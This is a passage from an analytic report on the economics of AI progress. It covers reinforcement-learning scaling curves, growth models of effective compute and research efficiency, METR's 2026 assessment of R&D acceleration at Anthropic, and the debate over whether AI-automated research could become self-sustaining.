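Here R0 is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 80%, and B is 1. It scores about 25% at a tenth of Cmid, 50% at Cmid, 75% at ten times Cmid and 79% at a hundred times. The first two tenfold increases in compute each add about 25 points, so a developer that had seen only those would have no reason to expect the third to add only 5.

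The ceiling also makes it risky to choose a method from small tests. A method that learns quickly may have a low ceiling, and the paper found that some methods that performed better on small budgets were projected to perform worse on large ones. It also reports that curves fitted to the early part of a run closely predicted the final result, which would let developers discard poor methods without paying for full runs.

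*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) is more cautious. It compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, where every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the observed results almost perfectly, because most training stops long before the plateau. In mathematics and on average, their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. Ord's charts cover a much wider range, but none of this evidence comes close to covering a further millionfold increase.

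These curves also describe training on a given set of tasks. A developer that has exhausted one set can build another, and Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心. The developer's returns then depend on the price of good new tasks as well as the price of compute.

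## Growth models: what efficiency does to the pace of progress

Even if each step in ability takes many times more compute than the last, a developer can keep taking equal steps every year by multiplying its effective compute by the same factor each year. It is less clear whether efficiency would keep multiplying if developers stopped raising their research budgets, and AI that does research may change the answer.

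### Equal steps from multiplying inputs

In the Rosetta Stone paper's formula, ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, X:

ability = 0.168 × ln X + a constant

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, the paper's main estimate. Effective compute then grows 24-fold a year, and ability rises by 0.168 × ln 24, or 0.53, every year. Compute contributes 0.23 of that and efficiency 0.30. A developer that starts with 10^24 operations adds 3 × 10^24 in the first year and 7.7 × 10^26 in the fifth, but the added compute raises ability by the same 0.23 in both years.

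A quadrupling is two doublings, so halving the growth of compute means doubling it every year.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly rise in ability | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6× | 24× | 0.53 | 100% |
| 2× | 6× | 12× | 0.42 | 78% |
| none | 6× | 6× | 0.30 | 56% |
| 2× | 2.4× | 4.9× | 0.27 | 50% |

In the second and third rows, methods improve as fast as before, so slower growth in compute has a limited effect on progress. In the last row, slower growth in compute also halves the growth of efficiency, which could happen because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work.

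### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists have a standard equation for this problem, which Charles Jones published in 1995. If K is efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments, then

yearly gain in K = θ × K^(1−β) × E^λ

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much faster progress gets when research grows, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by K gives the growth rate of efficiency:

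g = θ × E^λ / K^β

If β is above zero, the same experiments bring a smaller percentage gain as K rises. For g to stay constant, E^λ has to grow as fast as K^β, which requires

g = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Both growth rates are measured on a log scale, so fourfold growth counts as twice as much as twofold growth. If experiment compute grows fourfold a year, a ratio λ/β of 1.29 gives the sixfold gain in efficiency. If it only doubles each year, the same ratio gives a 2.4-fold gain, as in the last row of the table.

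A freeze on experiment compute would slow progress further. If β is 1, efficiency would rise by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. A developer whose methods had been improving sixfold a year would gain 2.8-fold in the first year of the freeze. Over three years, it would gain 6.4-fold, compared with 216-fold at the old pace.

There is good evidence from other industries that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the one before. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to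 find too. In the NanoGPT contest, the effort needed for a 1% saving has stayed steady, which suggests a β near zero instead, but only over a small range.

### What slower compute growth would cost

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker applied the research equation to METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's compute for training and experiments also grew exponentially.

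Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, that better methods come only from experiment compute, and that training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute. Growth in the horizon is then proportional to growth in compute, so if compute growth halves, the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. They expect progress in methods to slow gradually, with a half-life of months. With β at 1 and efficiency growth falling from sixfold to 2.4-fold, half of the adjustment takes between five and six months.

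The result holds only if, with methods fixed, the horizon follows a power law in training compute. They checked this with models of different sizes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, estimating most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after they corrected for models that departed from Chinchilla's rule. Ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. The same data imply that efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

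The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, an agent would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029, but the slowdown would delay this to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens in the slow period. If the flattening in the data is real, delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two.

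These dates depend on OpenAI's old projections and can't be tested yet, because the projected slowdown hasn't begun. The model also rules out any acceleration from AI that does research, because it assumes that chips are the only limit on research. Under that assumption, adding human or AI researchers doesn't speed up progress.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix by replacing E with E^0.33 × L^0.67, where L is the number of research staff. They took these exponents, and a λ/β of 0.95, from an essay about OpenAI by Ho and Whitfill. OpenAI's staff was growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because staff numbers grow slowly and training compute still contributes directly to ability.

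With fourfold growth in experiment compute, these values imply that efficiency grows only about 2.1-fold a year, which is less than most estimates. The values may therefore understate the returns to research. If AI agents count as staff and make L grow tenfold a year, efficiency grows 6.7-fold with the same values.

The formula also assumes that staff can always make up for missing experiments. A 10% increase in staff compensates for an 18% cut in compute, however few chips each researcher already has. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in this formula. If σ is below 1, more of one input is worth little without more of the other. With σ at 0.5, for instance, research input is

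1 / (0.33/E + 0.67/L)

The next table shows how much faster methods would improve at first if research labour suddenly multiplied while experiment compute stayed on its old path, assuming λ = 1.

| Research labour multiplied by | Speed of improvement in methods, σ = 1 | Speed of improvement in methods, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| 10 | 4.7× | 2.5× |
| 50 | 14× | 2.9× |
| Any number, however large | no limit | 3.0× |

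The value of σ matters more than anything else in the formula for the large increases in labour that AI might bring, but it hardly matters for small increases, so a laboratory's ordinary hiring provides little evidence about it. Direct evidence is scarce, as the title of Ho and Whitfill's essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggests.

METR (2026) studied a related question, whether coding and other research work can replace each other, using an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. One explanation for the rise is that coding became at least 23 times as fast, but the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two kinds of work is below 0.5. Researchers would then have moved time from coding to the other work that was limiting their progress. Another explanation is that coding sped up much less and extra code was more valuable than in the first case.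 Code output alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering raised the overall pace of AI progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need compute, and better methods account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress. The rest comes from more training compute and more spending on data.

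### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the question inside a leading laboratory. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and records of how efficiency had changed in pretraining and reinforcement learning.

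According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted free tokens but no payment. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's capability index, AECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

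This was more than many specialists expected. thezvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR itself considered a large acceleration surprising because, with diminishing returns and progress that had depended on growing compute, some other input would have had to grow very fast.

In the logarithmic model, doubling the pace of progress means squaring the yearly growth factor of effective compute. If the old pace was 24-fold growth a year, the doubled pace is 576-fold. With efficiency still improving sixfold, compute would have to grow 96-fold a year, which is far beyond any company's budget. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and the budget limit makes this easy to believe. But if compute kept growing fourfold, efficiency had to improve 144-fold a year.

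| Estimate | Speed-up | Yearly efficiency gain it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of METR's judgement | 1.3× | 16× |
| Index scores, models from all developers | 1.4× | 21× |
| Anthropic's own figure for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× | 55× |
| Index scores, Anthropic's models | 1.9× | 105× |
| METR's overall judgement | 2× | 144× |
| High end of METR's judgement | 3× | 3,500× |

The figures in the last column are so large that they cast some doubt on the conversion. The conversion counts everything except training compute as efficiency, including better reinforcement learning tasks and longer reasoning at test time, and it uses a return to compute measured on Llama models. Anthropic's methods may have improved extraordinarily fast, but index points may also have become easier to gain. METR warns that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*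 makes a similar point about the earlier acceleration in 2024, which it could document mainly in programming and mathematics.

The estimate also depends on the method of analysis and the models included. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times with other analysis choices, and was 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration was only catching up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure exceeds the 1.7 in Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

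### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which would most help someone decide whether the acceleration can last.

In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That reasoning fits the two-firm contest earlier in this report, in which a more efficient method is worth much more to a firm that keeps it secret.

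Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described AI as speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

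In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's earlier explanation of the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

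Staff report larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures come from informal Slack polls, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

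The research equation gives a rough check. To double overall progress with compute growth unchanged, methods have to improve about 2.8 times as fast. At first, that takes about 4.6 times as much research labour if σ is 1, and about 22 times as much if σ is 0.5. A 12-fold gain in productivity falls between the two, so that figure could be roughly right and still be compatible with METR's estimate. Research labour also has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace, because a one-time increase loses its effect as ideas get harder to find.

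Even if training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, other compute might. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic's coding, experiment design and synthetic data all use inference compute, which leading laboratories have expanded enormously. Anthropic's total spending on training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold in a year. If the company doubled its pace partly by running many more AI agents on many more chips, some of the acceleration came from higher spending, and slower spending would reduce it.

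### When research could sustain itself

Suppose AI agents do all the research. With a fixed number of chips, a method that halves the compute each agent needs lets the developer run twice as many, so L grows in proportion to K. Putting this into the research equation, with 0.67 as the exponent on labour, gives

g = constant × E^(0.33λ) × K^(0.67λ − β)

The strength of the loop is 0.67 × λ/β. If it is greater than 1, each improvement in methods makes the next one come faster, even with no new chips. This assumes that better methods reduce the compute needed for training as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run agents.

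Ho and Whitfill's λ/β of 0.95 gives a strength of 0.64. But those values imply that past progress was unusually slow. Choosing λ/β to match other estimates of past progress, with experiment compute growing fourfold and staff 1.6-fold, gives very different strengths.

| Past yearly gain in efficiency | λ/β | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 3× | 1.42 | 0.95 |
| 6× | 2.32 | 1.55 |
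| 10× | 2.98 | 2.0 |

Published efficiency estimates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold. If slowly growing teams of people achieved sixfold yearly gains, research must respond strongly to its inputs, and a rapidly growing workforce of agents could cause runaway progress. The results depend heavily on the chosen parameters, as Robinson (2026) warns in *RSI Simulator*, a web game built on such models.

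As long as compute keeps growing, a loop below the threshold still multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − strength), which is 1.25 at a strength of 0.2 and 2.75 at 0.64.

### Naam's case against a runaway

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate puts the loop's strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where the threshold is 1, well below every row of the table. Naam still expects very fast progress, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

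Naam's evidence includes OpenAI's record of its models' performance on real research tasks. Without human help, they completed 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they completed 80% of the time were about 15 minutes long, and July's result was no better than the average. Based on its benchmark scores, GPT-5.6 Sol should have completed tasks of about four hours at the same rate. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but thinks this can't explain a 16-fold gap. Anthropic's figures also show that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely alone.

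In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that using large numbers of agents saves time but does much less to help them solve harder problems. This could reconcile a weak loop with fast progress in the past. If useful research grew only as the number of agents to the power of 0.1, the strength in the table's sixfold row would be about 0.16 instead of 1.55. But Naam notes that there are few experiments on large groups of agents.

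METR's assessment came out six weeks after Naam's first essay and weakens the essay's argument that progress showed no sign of accelerating. It weakens the argument about autonomy less. METR found that Anthropic's gains came mainly from AI assisting people, and that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". As long as people have to choose the tasks and rescue failed attempts, research labour can't grow in proportion to the number of agents, and the loop in the equation isn't closed.

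### The case for a much faster pace

According to Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects autonomy to arrive suddenly. He compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. In both fields, developers can check many answers automatically and let models practise thousands of times. Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it works faster and never stops. Such researchers could also build tens of thousands of times more environments for reinforcement learning, which would make good training tasks much cheaper.

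The effect of 50 times more research labour depends on the chips available for experiments. With σ at 1, methods would at first improve 14 times as fast, and overall progress would be about eight times as fast. With σ at 0.5, overall progress would only double, and no amount of extra labour could make it more than about 2.1 times as fast without more compute for experiments. Anthropic would then already be close to that limit. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithms that would take effect within 12 months, which is a reason to doubt that σ is so low. But METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

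With logarithmic returns, ability would grow far more slowly than effective compute, even in a runaway. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that a company going as fast as possible would multiply its effective compute a millionfold in the first year after fully automating its research. In the Rosetta Stone paper's formula, that adds 2.3 to ability, a little over four years of progress at the old pace. Redwood Research's own method gives a similar figure of five years. It also estimates that each tenfold increase adds roughly one standard deviation of human ability within a profession, so agents that started the year nearly as good as the best human researchers would end it about six standard deviations beyond them. Redwood Research calls the whole exercise speculative, and part of the evidence is a comparison of exam results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.
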